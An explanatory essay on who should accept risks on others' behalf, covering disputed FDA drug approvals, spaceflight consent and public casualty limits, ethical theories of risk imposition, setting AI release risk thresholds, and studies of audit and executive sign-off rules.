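The evidence for eteplirsen was thin. In a trial of 12 boys, those given it did no better in a six-minute walking test than those on a placebo. A 2013 article reported large increases in dystrophin, but Woodcock and the reviewers came to agree that the article was misleading. A later test on muscle samples from 12 other patients found that dystrophin had increased by an average of about 0.3 per cent of the normal level.

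Woodcock favoured accelerated approval. This route allows FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a laboratory measure, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The maker must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. Brennan (2016) reports in *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug* that FDA's outside advisers voted 7–3 against ordinary approval, with three abstentions, and 7–6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six who voted for accelerated approval were consumer or patient representatives.

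Woodcock argued that regulators try hard to avoid approving useless drugs but think too little about the mistake of rejecting useful ones, which harms dying patients. The strength of this argument depends on how much harm a useless drug does. Suppose a working drug is worth 10 units to a patient, and a useless one does 1 unit of harm through infusions and false hope. Approval is then worthwhile if the chance that the drug works is above 1 in 11. But if a useless drug also draws patients and money away from better treatments, the harm might be 10 units, and the chance would have to be above one half.

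Ellis Unger, the senior official whose office had reviewed the drug, filed a formal appeal (Unger 2016, in *Agency Scientific Dispute*). He accepted that a small increase in dystrophin might help some patients, but argued that this possibility was not a reasonable likelihood. He also warned that approval would suggest political pressure could guide FDA's decisions. Woodcock replied that there was no established minimum for dystrophin, and relied on her 30 years' experience at the agency. She also told the appeal board that the maker, Sarepta, "needed to be capitalized". Without approval, she said, it could not afford to continue its research, which may have been true but was not evidence that the drug worked.

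*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) describes the board's findings. Luciana Borio, the board's chair and FDA's acting chief scientist, wrote the memo to the agency's head, Robert Califf. She reported that Unger had had a fair chance to argue and that Woodcock had considered the evidence. But before staff had finished their draft reviews, Woodcock had told them that she intended to approve the drug, and most then saw no point in objecting further. Only Woodcock had ruled on Unger's scientific objections. The board urged Califf to review the science or appoint experts to do so. Borio personally thought the data inadequate and noted that a much higher dose might have worked better.

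Califf deferred to Woodcock and found no undue influence. BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) reports his view that a political appointee should not decide on individual products. This sensibly protects against political interference, but it left Woodcock's judgement without an independent scientific review, which a panel of experts could have provided without involving a politician. At NASA, by contrast, when a technical authority refuses, someone more senior must decide.

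FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016 and published Califf's decision the same day, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*. Califf had written that the drug's flawed development should not set a broad precedent. Yet FDA later approved golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug that it had first refused, on the same kind of evidence. Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that the official who granted Sarepta's appeal also criticised the company's failure to run eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time. In June 2024 Singer and Wang still listed the benefit of both drugs as unverified.

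### Aducanumab

FDA's experts were divided over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With more complete data, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22 per cent, while the other showed no benefit. Scans also showed swelling or small bleeds in the brains of about 40 per cent of patients on the high dose.

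The FDA's neurology staff found the positive trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer wrote that the evidence did not show that the drug worked. In November 2020 the agency asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

In June 2021 FDA granted accelerated approval on a different ground. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of FDA's drug centre, supported approval because she considered this reasonably likely to slow the disease. FDA had not asked the advisers to vote on that argument, and three of them resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. In 2024 Biogen abandoned the drug and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so the scientific dispute was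 never settled.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a single infusion of a modified virus carrying a gene for a short version of dystrophin. *Postmarketing Safety or Effectiveness Data Needed* (Lev-Ari, 2016, updated after the vote) reports that FDA's advisers voted 8–6 in favour of accelerated approval in May 2023. Peter Marks, who ran the centre for biological products, then overruled reviewers and approved it for children aged four and five who could walk. BioPharma Dive reported that his memo became public the day after FDA announced the approval.

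The confirmatory trial compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven. After a year, the treated boys had gained 2.57 points on a movement scale and those given the placebo had gained 1.92. A difference that large would arise by chance about 24 per cent of the time if the drug did nothing, so the trial failed on its main measure. The treated boys did better than the placebo group on other measures, getting up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster, covering 10 metres 0.42 seconds faster and climbing four steps 0.36 seconds faster.

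In June 2024 Marks gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. He overruled three review teams and two directors, according to Ars Technica's *Top FDA official overrules staff to approve gene therapy that failed trial* (2024). The FDA had not held an advisory meeting, and Marks had already signalled publicly that approval was likely, as BioCentury's *Sarepta sees clear path to DMD gene therapy Elevidys review* (2024) reported.

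In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks relied on the timed tests, a moderate link between some of them and levels of the new protein, and the biology of the disease. He also argued that waiting would allow irreversible decline. Singer and Wang answered that Sarepta had not planned in advance how to correct for testing many measures. Testing a useless drug on ten independent measures gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result. The two strongest results weaken this objection, because their p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0048 are small enough to pass a standard correction for ten measures. However, a correction applied after the results are known is less convincing than one planned beforehand.

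The size of the benefit is a bigger problem for Marks's case. In his memo, he compared the results with published estimates of the smallest change that matters to patients, and said the improvements in rising and climbing were well above these thresholds. He gave the improvement in rising as 0.4 rises per second, with a range of 0.02 to 0.07, so 0.4 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.04, against a threshold of 0.023. For climbing, he compared 0.16 steps per second with a threshold of 0.035 "tasks" per second. If a task means all four steps, the improvement was 0.04 tasks per second, only just above the threshold. The improvement in walking speed was below its threshold, as Marks acknowledged. Outsiders can find these weaknesses because FDA published the signer's reasoning, whereas the public never learned who had signed for the Artemis 2 heat shield.

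The evidence was weakest for patients who could not walk. Sarepta had safety data on only eight of them. Even if the treatment killed one such patient in ten, there would be a 43 per cent chance of seeing no deaths among eight. Singer and Wang also pointed out that patients whom Elevidys fails to help probably could not receive a better gene therapy of the same type later, because the treatment primes the immune system to attack the virus that carries the gene.

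According to a later update to The Medical Letter (2024), two patients who could not walk had died of acute liver failure by June 2025, and Sarepta suspended the drug's use in that group. In July FDA asked the company to stop all shipments, then allowed them to resume for patients who could walk. In November it limited the approval to those patients and added its most prominent type of warning, about liver failure. The drug was still on the market in August 2026, when FDA's *Supplement Approval* (2026) added to the label an antibody test for selecting patients.

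The deaths do not show that the reviewers were right about everything. They had opposed the wider approval mainly because they saw no proven benefit, and had thought the safety data acceptable for such a serious disease. Marks agreed with them about safety. But if he had followed their advice, FDA would not have extended the approval to patients who could not walk. Their dissent was most useful as a warning about how little anyone knew about these patients.

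### Consent and an independent regulator

These three disputes were about drugs that patients, or their parents, could refuse. Consent protects patients only if they understand the evidence, and Singer and Wang worried that Sarepta's uncorrected statistics would mislead families. Desperate patients may also feel they have little choice. Even so, Woodcock's judgment that eteplirsen was worth the risk did not oblige anyone to take it.

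The person who approved each drug also worked for a regulator, not for the company selling it. That independence has limits, since FDA relies heavily on data from manufacturers and Woodcock considered Sarepta's finances. But Sarepta could not approve its own drug, and FDA could restrict it after the deaths.

Bystanders to other technologies may have neither protection. When an AI developer such as Anthropic decides that a model's benefits justify its risks, it is judging its own product, and many of the people at risk never agreed to use it.

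## Risks borne by people who have not agreed to them

A family living under a rocket's flight path cannot refuse the launch the way a patient can refuse a drug. The person who signs for a risk is seldom exposed to it. For example, whoever accepted the risk of the Artemis 2 heat shield stayed on the ground while four astronauts flew with it.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people concerned into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide. A mountaineer belongs to all three groups, so the climb raises few questions of fairness. A factory raises more when its owner decides and profits while the neighbours breathe the fumes. Hansson's method is meant to identify such combinations of roles.

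### Passengers and bystanders in spaceflight

When people are put at risk, whether by a waiver or otherwise, NASA requires their official spokesperson and supervisors to formally consent on their behalf. NASA's Administrator is the official spokesperson for the general public and consents to any risk to the public's safety or property.

The rule makes one official, the Administrator, answerable for the danger to the public, but the Administrator also runs the agency that wants to launch. The president appoints the Administrator and the Senate confirms the choice, so US voters have some indirect influence over who accepts the risk on their behalf, while people in other countries under the flight path have none.

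US rules for commercial spaceflight let passengers decide whether to accept the risk. The operator must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, according to the FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*. The operator must also disclose how many flights and serious mishaps the vehicle has had and whether anyone corrected the causes, according to the text reproduced by the legal reference site Counsel Stack. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions. Each then signs and dates a consent that names the vehicle and states that they understand the risk and are aboard voluntarily (Code of Federal Regulations (2016)).

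Bystanders do not sign anything to accept the risk, so the rules instead limit their risk of becoming casualties, meaning people who are killed or seriously injured. The limits are in *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

| People at risk | Limit for each person, per launch | Limit for the whole group, per launch |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers who have consented | None | None |
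| Workers at neighbouring launch operations | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Other members of the public on the ground | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty | 0.0001 expected casualties |

Operators must also keep the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft to 1 in a million. The same limits apply separately when a vehicle returns from orbit.

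The company's mission director gives final approval for the launch but cannot authorize exceeding these limits, however valuable the payload. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended the same two public limits and wanted regulators to publish such criteria before anyone used them. It reasoned that the limits would keep the yearly risk to people on the ground at about a third of the risk from ordinary aviation.

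That reasoning depends on the number of launches. If 200 launches a year all reached the group limit, the public could expect one casualty every 50 years. Someone exposed to the maximum individual risk from each of 100 launches a year would have a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, even though every launch complied with the rule.

A separate requirement covers failures that would be disastrous if they happened. The operator can meet it by installing a system that ends the flight if the rocket goes off course, by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, or by satisfying the FAA that the vehicle has proved reliable enough. Under the second option, the operator has to assume that the failure occurs, so it cannot meet the limit by arguing that the failure is unlikely.

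### A plant with a million neighbours

Philosophers disagree about why anyone may put a bystander at risk at all, and the launch limits do not settle this. One invented case shows where their answers differ.

A chemical plant that adds a 1 in a million yearly risk of death for each of a million neighbours can be expected to kill one of them a year. Yet the risk it adds to each person's year is only about as large as the risk of dying that each of us ordinarily faces every hour, according to Econlib.

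The benefits are unequal. Suppose 100,000 of the neighbours work for the plant or supply it and each gain £500 a year, while the other 900,000 each gain £1 a year through lower local taxes. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the risk costs each person £2 a year. The plant's total benefit is £50.9 million a year and the total cost of the risk is £2 million, but 900,000 people are each £1 a year worse off.

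Standard risk analysis would approve the plant because the total benefit exceeds the total expected harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts that this method can save lives when a decision covers many similar events. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will actually survive each year. The argument also works for the plant if the deaths come one at a time, since about 40 people would die over 40 years.

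But the same figures could describe a plant with a 1 in a million yearly chance of an explosion that kills all million neighbours. The expected number of deaths is still one a year, yet in almost every year nobody dies, and if the explosion happens, the victims do not live to benefit from any safe years that follow. Hansson notes that even a society that applied the method to every decision could not average out a nuclear war.

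Hansson's other objection is about fairness. Suppose a factory can stop a gas leak by sending in a repairman who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or by venting the gas over 10,000 people who would each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and venting means 10. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because comparing expected deaths allows gains to others to cancel out a loss to one person.

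### Reading consent from behaviour

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate what risks society had already accepted. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as sports, than from involuntary ones. He also suggested that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk.

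Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked the same data and found that these results depended heavily on the assumptions. Part of the evidence for the cube rule was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for ordinary work, the extra pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk. For voluntary activities, the best fit to Starr's figures was a power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit would justify only about 3.5 times the risk.

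The curve for involuntary risks was based on four data points. One was for natural hazards, which have no benefit, so its position was arbitrary. Without that point, the curve became roughly a sixth-power rule, under which doubling the benefit would justify 64 times the risk. The new curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, so the data did not support any fixed ratio between them. Otway and Cohen still thought that being able to control or avoid a risk was important to whether people accepted it.

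Past behaviour is also poor evidence of consent. Some of the plant's neighbours may stay because they can't afford to move, and others may not know about the risk. When psychologists in the 1970s asked people directly to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies, respondents generally thought the existing risks were too high. Dread of a hazard and uncertainty about it explained much of how risky it seemed. In a repeat of the survey almost 40 years later, dread mattered even more, and it was more closely tied to whether a risk was involuntary or uncontrollable.

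### Rights against being put at risk

Perhaps each neighbour has a right not to be endangered, whatever the total benefit. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, distinguishes claiming a right that someone not do something from merely saying that it would be bad if they did. If neighbours have such a right, the plant's owner cannot justify the risk by pointing to other people's wages.

If people had a right not to be exposed to any risk without their agreement, however small, most of ordinary life would be forbidden. Driving through a town or using a toaster in a block of flats slightly raises other people's risk of death. The obvious solution is a threshold below which the right does not apply, but Robert Nozick objected that rights do not normally work this way. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though the loss is tiny, so it is unclear why imposing a tiny chance of death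 would not violate someone's rights too.

A threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year, applied to each plant separately, would allow 20 plants in the same district that each expose every neighbour to a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, although their combined risk would be twice the threshold.

Judith Jarvis Thomson considered someone who turns on a stove and accidentally causes a neighbour's death. According to Zimmerman's *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), she held that it was permissible to turn on the stove but that the person ought not to have caused the death. By similar reasoning, the plant might be allowed to run and its owner might still owe something to the family of anyone it kills. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the observation that some risks need the other person's consent and others do not, and that someone who imposes a risk must at least sometimes pay for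 the resulting harm. This fits ordinary moral judgement well, but a regulator would still need to know which risks require consent.

### Justifying the risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism requires an action to be justifiable to every individual. A principle fails if someone could reasonably reject it for personal reasons, and many small gains cannot be added together to outweigh one person's large loss. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) compares two ways of applying contractualism to risk.

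Scanlon originally looked at complaints after the event. The chance that the plant kills at least one neighbour in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent,

and over ten years a death is almost certain. The victim's complaint is far stronger than that of a worker who would lose £500 a year, so the plant should close. But this reasoning would also rule out most road traffic, because somebody is sure to die on the roads.

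Johann Frick instead assesses complaints before the event and discounts each one by how unlikely the harm is. Each neighbour then has only a millionth of the complaint they would have against certain death. The plant can therefore run, because it leaves most neighbours only £1 a year worse off, while closing it would cost each worker £498 after allowing for the lower risk. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick.

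Rüger objects that Frick's approach gives too much importance to whether anyone knows who the victim will be. In one of his examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes and makes you choose between letting him kill the one in the weakest box and letting him disfigure the other 25. If you can see who is in the weakest box, under Frick's principle you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who dies, and under the same principle you should let that hostage die. Rüger thinks the right choice should not depend on whether you can see into the boxes.

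The plant's owner could exploit the same feature by not testing people. Suppose the plant's emissions kill only people with a rare gene. If the owner tested everyone, those with the gene would have a strong complaint, but if nobody took the test, every complaint would remain tiny. Frick replies to a similar case that ignorance excuses the decision only if finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably be expected to spend, so the owner could not refuse a cheap test. This is a good answer for the plant, but someone independent must decide what counts as too expensive.

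Frick's approach also makes it hard to explain why victims or the families of those who die are owed anything afterwards, if the risk was justifiable to everyone beforehand. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the theory cannot explain this, even though the promise of compensation is often part of what makes a risky practice acceptable.

### Autonomy and fair exchange

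The legal philosopher John Oberdiek holds that imposing a risk can harm someone even if no accident follows, because it takes away safe options and so reduces the person's autonomy. If someone buries a mine under one of two paths to your house, you have lost a safe way home even if you always take the other path. People who live near a hazardous plant can avoid its risk only by moving away.

*Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* rejects the idea that risk is itself a harm, whether risk depends on what people have reason to believe or is an objective fact about the world. The disagreement matters most for large risks that never lead to an accident. If the risk is 1 in a million, the neighbours' lives would go on much as before, and the loss of autonomy seems too slight to justify closing the plant. But that loss helps explain why the owner should tell them about the danger, since people can't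 choose sensibly where to live without knowing about it.

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk, which a greater benefit to other people is not enough to override. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because a stranger's driving rarely helps pedestrians. Drivers can justify the risks they impose on one another if all of them gain from being allowed to drive. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. For example, you may live near a factory whose products you never buy, while its customers live near another factory that makes something you use.

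Such a system could still expose one class of people to most of the danger while another gets most of the benefit. Hansson's final rule therefore allows a risk only if it is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. The rule requires the plant's owner to explain why each of the 900,000 should bear the risk, and a total for the whole population is not enough. The owner might show that the people exposed benefit equally from plants elsewhere, or might pay them more.

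This is the most useful of the theories for judging the plant, because it identifies who is losing and points to a remedy. Its weak point is the word "system", since an owner could claim that almost any risk is part of some larger exchange. Hansson acknowledges that the rule needs more detail before anyone can apply it. A regulator could require the owner to name the other benefits and show that these neighbours receive them.

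### What can stand in for consent

Requiring every neighbour's consent will not work. Even if only 1 person in 100,000 would refuse, the chance that a million people all agree is less than 1 in 20,000. The requirement would also let any neighbour stop the others from driving or heating their homes, since both put people nearby at some risk.

Legislation replaces individual consent with a vote, and the result depends on who can vote. If only the million neighbours vote, the 900,000 who lose £1 each could close the plant. If the whole country votes and everyone outside the district gains, the neighbours could lose heavily. A law can protect the minority by limiting individual risk, as the launch rules do, and it can be repealed if voters change their minds.

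An independent regulator can check the owner's estimates and has no share in the profits. But regulators need a mandate to decide how much risk to allow, because expertise in chemistry is not enough to determine how much risk the neighbours should accept. The plant's risk is right at the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, where British inspectors do not normally press for further reductions, even though the plant can be expected to kill someone every year.

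Compensating people in advance would be cheap in this case. Paying £2 a year to each of the 900,000 would cost £1.8 million, or £18 for each person who gains £500. Paying compensation after a death would require identifying the victim. At an ordinary death rate of 1 in a million an hour, nearly 9,000 of the neighbours would die each year anyway. If the plant causes a common cancer, nobody could distinguish the extra death from normal variation or tell which family to pay. Hansson points out that studies of whole populations often cannot detect even an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100.

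The owner could also convene a panel of randomly chosen neighbours to question the engineers for several days and then recommend conditions. In a panel of 100, about 90 would come from the group that loses. The panel could ask for cleaner equipment or a share of the profits, which a yes-or-no vote does not allow. Its members cannot consent for everyone else, and the owner might ignore them unless the regulator had to answer their recommendations in writing. These methods work best together, with a law setting the limit, a regulator checking the estimate, and the people exposed helping to decide the conditions and compensation.

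### Who may set the limits for AI

Users of an AI model are a little like space passengers, since they can read about the dangers and choose not to use the model. No user agreement covers bystanders, such as someone who falls ill because a stranger used the model to make a pathogen.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators should ultimately define how much AI risk is too much. Because risk estimates are unreliable, it recommends that companies for now define their own risk thresholds, use them to work out which model capabilities would be too dangerous, and rely mainly on those capability limits when making decisions. This is practical, but in the meantime the company decides how much danger other people should face, including how many deaths would be tolerable. The company may be the best judge of what its model can do, but that gives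 it no special claim to make this decision.

A numerical risk limit borrowed from another industry would not be enough to decide whether to release an AI model. Suppose a model added a 1 in a million yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people. Each person's risk would be the same as the plant's, but the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year. To meet the launch rules' limit of 0.0001 expected casualties, the chance of the catastrophe would have to be below 1 in 80 trillion, which nobody could show. The launch rule for disastrous failures is a better guide, because it addresses what would happen if the failure occurred and whether anyone could stop it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall model files that the public has downloaded.

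Surveys could help a regulator choose a limit. Researchers could ask people to compare imaginary AI policies with different benefits and chances of disaster, as they did with weight-loss devices. But few people can say how differently they would feel about a risk of 1 in a million and one of 1 in 10 million, and their answers will depend on uncertain benefits. Averaging the answers would also hide the people who would refuse the risk whatever the benefits, and they could not opt out of a worldwide disaster. Surveys are therefore better evidence of what worries people, and of which trade-offs they reject, than of the exact level of risk they would accept.

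People in other countries are harder to include in decisions about risk. The US limits on launch risk cover all members of the public, so a casualty abroad counts as much as one in Florida, but the US government alone set them. A national AI regulator could count foreign deaths equally and still give foreigners no say. A treaty could give foreign governments a say, though many governments represent their own citizens badly.

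Future generations cannot vote, answer a survey or receive compensation from a company that no longer exists. Hansson's exchange is difficult to apply to them because they cannot impose risks on us in return, although they may inherit cures and wealth. Present voters could appoint someone to argue for future generations, but this person would have to guess what they want. The case for caution on their behalf is strongest for irreversible harm, since later generations can reverse many bad policies but not an extinction.

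### The cost of waiting

Refusing a risk can also harm people who never agreed to the refusal. Suppose the plant makes a medicine that saves five of the 10,000 patients who need it each year, and no other plant can make it. Closing the plant would, on average, prevent one death among the neighbours and cause five among the patients. Each patient's risk of death would rise by 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the risk the plant imposes on a neighbour. Under Frick's approach, the patients have a much stronger complaint than the neighbours.

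*Risk Within Reason* argues that society often gives too much weight to the risks of acting compared with the risks of not acting, and to hard-to-estimate risks from new technologies. It also warns that safety spending is likely to be extravagant when the people protected do not share the cost. For example, the plant's neighbours might demand a £100 million filter if only the patients had to pay for it.

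A fair release decision has to count both the people a dangerous AI system would kill and the patients who would die because a useful one arrived late. A defender of rights can answer that killing a neighbour is worse than failing to save a patient. That distinction has some force, but it is hard to believe that it would justify an unlimited number of preventable deaths.

However, the argument from delay does not support every early release. As with a delayed nuclear power station, only the benefits lost during the delay count. If a year of further testing postponed a treatment that saves 10,000 people a year, the delay would lead to 10,000 deaths, which can be weighed against the risk that the testing might remove. The developer would also have to show that it could not deliver most of the benefit more safely, for instance by giving hospitals access before the general public. If the danger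 is extinction, the future patients are at risk too.

The developer should not be the only one to compare the lives lost by waiting with the lives at risk from release, because it profits from release. Nor should a regulator make the comparison alone if the public will blame it for an accident but not for a delay. One remedy is to require the regulator to publish both estimates together, so that patients and bystanders can challenge them.

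## Whether sign-off produces accountability or defensive paperwork

A signature requirement is useful only if it changes what people do before they sign. A manager who will have to answer for an accident may read the test results more closely, ask for another test or refuse to go ahead. The same manager may instead collect documents that would look good at an inquiry, such as a consultant's report and written assurances from subordinates. Both are sensible reactions to the fear of blame, but only the first should leave a record of extra tests or refusals.

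| Evidence | If signers look harder | If signers protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Work before signing | More tests and more changes to the system | More documents, disclaimers and assurances from subordinates |
| Refusals | Signers mainly stop bad proposals | Signers stop good and bad proposals alike, or approve anything with a thick enough file |
| Harm | Falls | Stays the same, or moves to matters nobody signs for |
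| Cost | Rises | Rises |

In most organisations, serious accidents are too rare to show whether sign-off produces accountability or defensive paperwork. Accounting offers better data, because thousands of companies publish accounts every year and governments have changed the rules on who signs them.

### Auditors who sign in their own names

In Britain, audit reports on company accounts used to carry only the accounting firm's signature. For financial years beginning from April 2008, the partner leading the audit has also had to sign personally.

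Researchers can't directly observe how good an audit was, so they rely on indirect signs, such as abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received as cash, and they often depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. If accruals are unusually large for that kind of business, managers may have overstated the profit and the auditor may have allowed it.

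*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the rule that made engagement partners sign audit reports. In the first year, abnormal accruals fell, and companies became less likely to meet the kind of earnings target that tempts managers to adjust their figures. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts. Reported profits became more informative to investors, but audit fees rose.

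The study also compared British companies with similar ones in the US and elsewhere in Europe over the same period. This was especially important because the rule came in during the financial crisis, which changed accounts everywhere. If, for example, abnormal accruals had fallen from 6 to 5 per cent of assets in Britain and from 6 to 5.4 per cent elsewhere, the rule could explain only 0.4 points of the one-point fall in Britain.

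Some of these results fit either hypothesis. Higher fees could pay for more checking or for the partner's added personal risk. Auditors could also qualify more reports because they are more careful or because they are more frightened. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 companies have bad accounts, and auditors qualify 30 reports, 25 of them rightly. After a signature rule, they qualify 45. Careful auditors might be right about 40 of the 45, while frightened ones might be right about only 27. The finding that profit figures became more informative is better evidence of care, because extra caution alone probably would not make a company's figures more useful. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, similarly found that British financial analysts had better information after the change, partly because audits had improved.

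The US chose a weaker rule. Since 2017 audit firms have had to name the lead partner in a separate filing, Form AP, within 35 days of the audit report's release. The report still carries the firm's signature. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name*, tested several measures of audit quality against several comparison groups. Any immediate effect appeared only with certain measures, comparison groups or kinds of company. They concluded that they could not detect a significant change in audit quality due to the rule, as CFO Dive reported. They also checked how large an effect they could have missed, since failing to detect an improvement does not prove that there was none.

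Another American study, *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019), did find that audits became better, faster and more expensive in the rule's first year. But audits might have improved without the rule, so this is weak evidence without a comparison to similar companies outside the rule, which is why the comparison groups used by Cunningham and colleagues matter.

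The British and American results probably differ partly because the rules do. A British partner signs the report that shareholders read, whereas an American partner is named in a form that few shareholders will look up. American partners were also already under internal checks and outside oversight, as opponents of the rule argued beforehand, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). Being named probably added little pressure when inspectors already examined their work. The financial crisis may also explain part of the British result, if it affected British companies differently from the foreign ones.

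Naming audit partners publicly can make auditing worse. In an economic model by Deng, Kim and Ye, partners whose names are public cut their fees aggressively to win clients and advance their careers. Because clients choose the auditor, partners can also benefit from a reputation for pleasing clients.

### Executives who certify accounts

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies to certify the companies' accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

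In the summer of 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices hardly responded, perhaps because investors already knew which companies were sound. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that the shares of the 42 banking groups covered by the order rose. Outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so they may have learned more from the certifications.

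*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the act, managers made less use of accounting estimates to inflate profits but more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions can harm the company, but the resulting accounts are true, so an executive can certify them honestly. One would expect this shift if signers protect themselves, but the certificates may not have caused it, because the act also created a new audit regulator and required checks on companies' internal controls.

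Many chief executives now ask the managers below them to sign certificates too. This can direct questions to the people who know the answers, or it can just give the chief executive signed assurances to use in their own defense. A signature does not prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, said that subordinates had deceived him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

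### Named managers in British banks

Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has tried to prevent that defence by requiring banks to state in advance, in writing, what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager, but they must show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of survey respondents said it had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the respondents worked for firms that the authority supervises. The regime also began on the same day for every British bank, so there were no similar British banks outside it to compare them with.

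A more informative case is that of the bank TSB, which moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, after which many of them lost access to their accounts. The supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the bank had enough assurance of this. Other managers could learn from the decision that a supplier's letter is not enough. But such penalties have been rare, and a manager who expects one only after a public disaster may not worry about it much.

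The "reasonable steps" test gives managers a legitimate reason to keep records, but also an incentive to accumulate paperwork. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant to eventually halve the regime's burden on firms. The Treasury wanted to remove from the law the requirement that firms certify less senior staff every year, but keep the requirement for named senior managers. If the regime's benefit comes mainly from knowing who is responsible, ending yearly certification should do little to reduce it.

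### When accountability improves judgement

Later experiments did not support the popular claim that people become more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. A 2012 article by Shu and colleagues reported this effect in laboratory tests and in a trial involving more than 13,000 car insurance policies, in which customers who signed first declared about 10 per cent more miles. The original researchers and two new colleagues, Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, failed to reproduce it in five experiments with 4,559 people in total and in a sixth with 1,235 (Kristal and colleagues, 2020). The journal retracted the 2012 article in 2021, after other researchers showed that the insurance data were fabricated. The later experiments tested only where the signature goes on the form, so they do not show that signing makes no difference.

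Better evidence comes from experiments in which people expect to explain their judgements. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). When people knew what their audience thought, they tended to move towards that view. When they learned only after committing to an answer that they would have to explain it, they looked for reasons why they had been right. They thought more carefully and self-critically when they learned early on that they would answer to an audience whose views they did not know and that was well informed, cared about accuracy and had a legitimate reason to ask.

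It also helped if the audience judged people more on how they reached a decision than on how it turned out. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, students decided how much more money to put into a product after an earlier investment had gone badly. Those who expected to be judged on their decision process were less inclined to keep funding the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the result. Someone judged on results has a reason to keep hoping that the first decision will turn out well.

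These were short experiments, mostly on students with no careers or court cases at stake, so the effect sizes may not carry over to launch decisions. But the conditions match what often goes wrong in those decisions. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers knew what their customer wanted to hear. A signer is more likely to think hard if an independent reviewer with no known preference asks questions months earlier, before anyone has announced a date.

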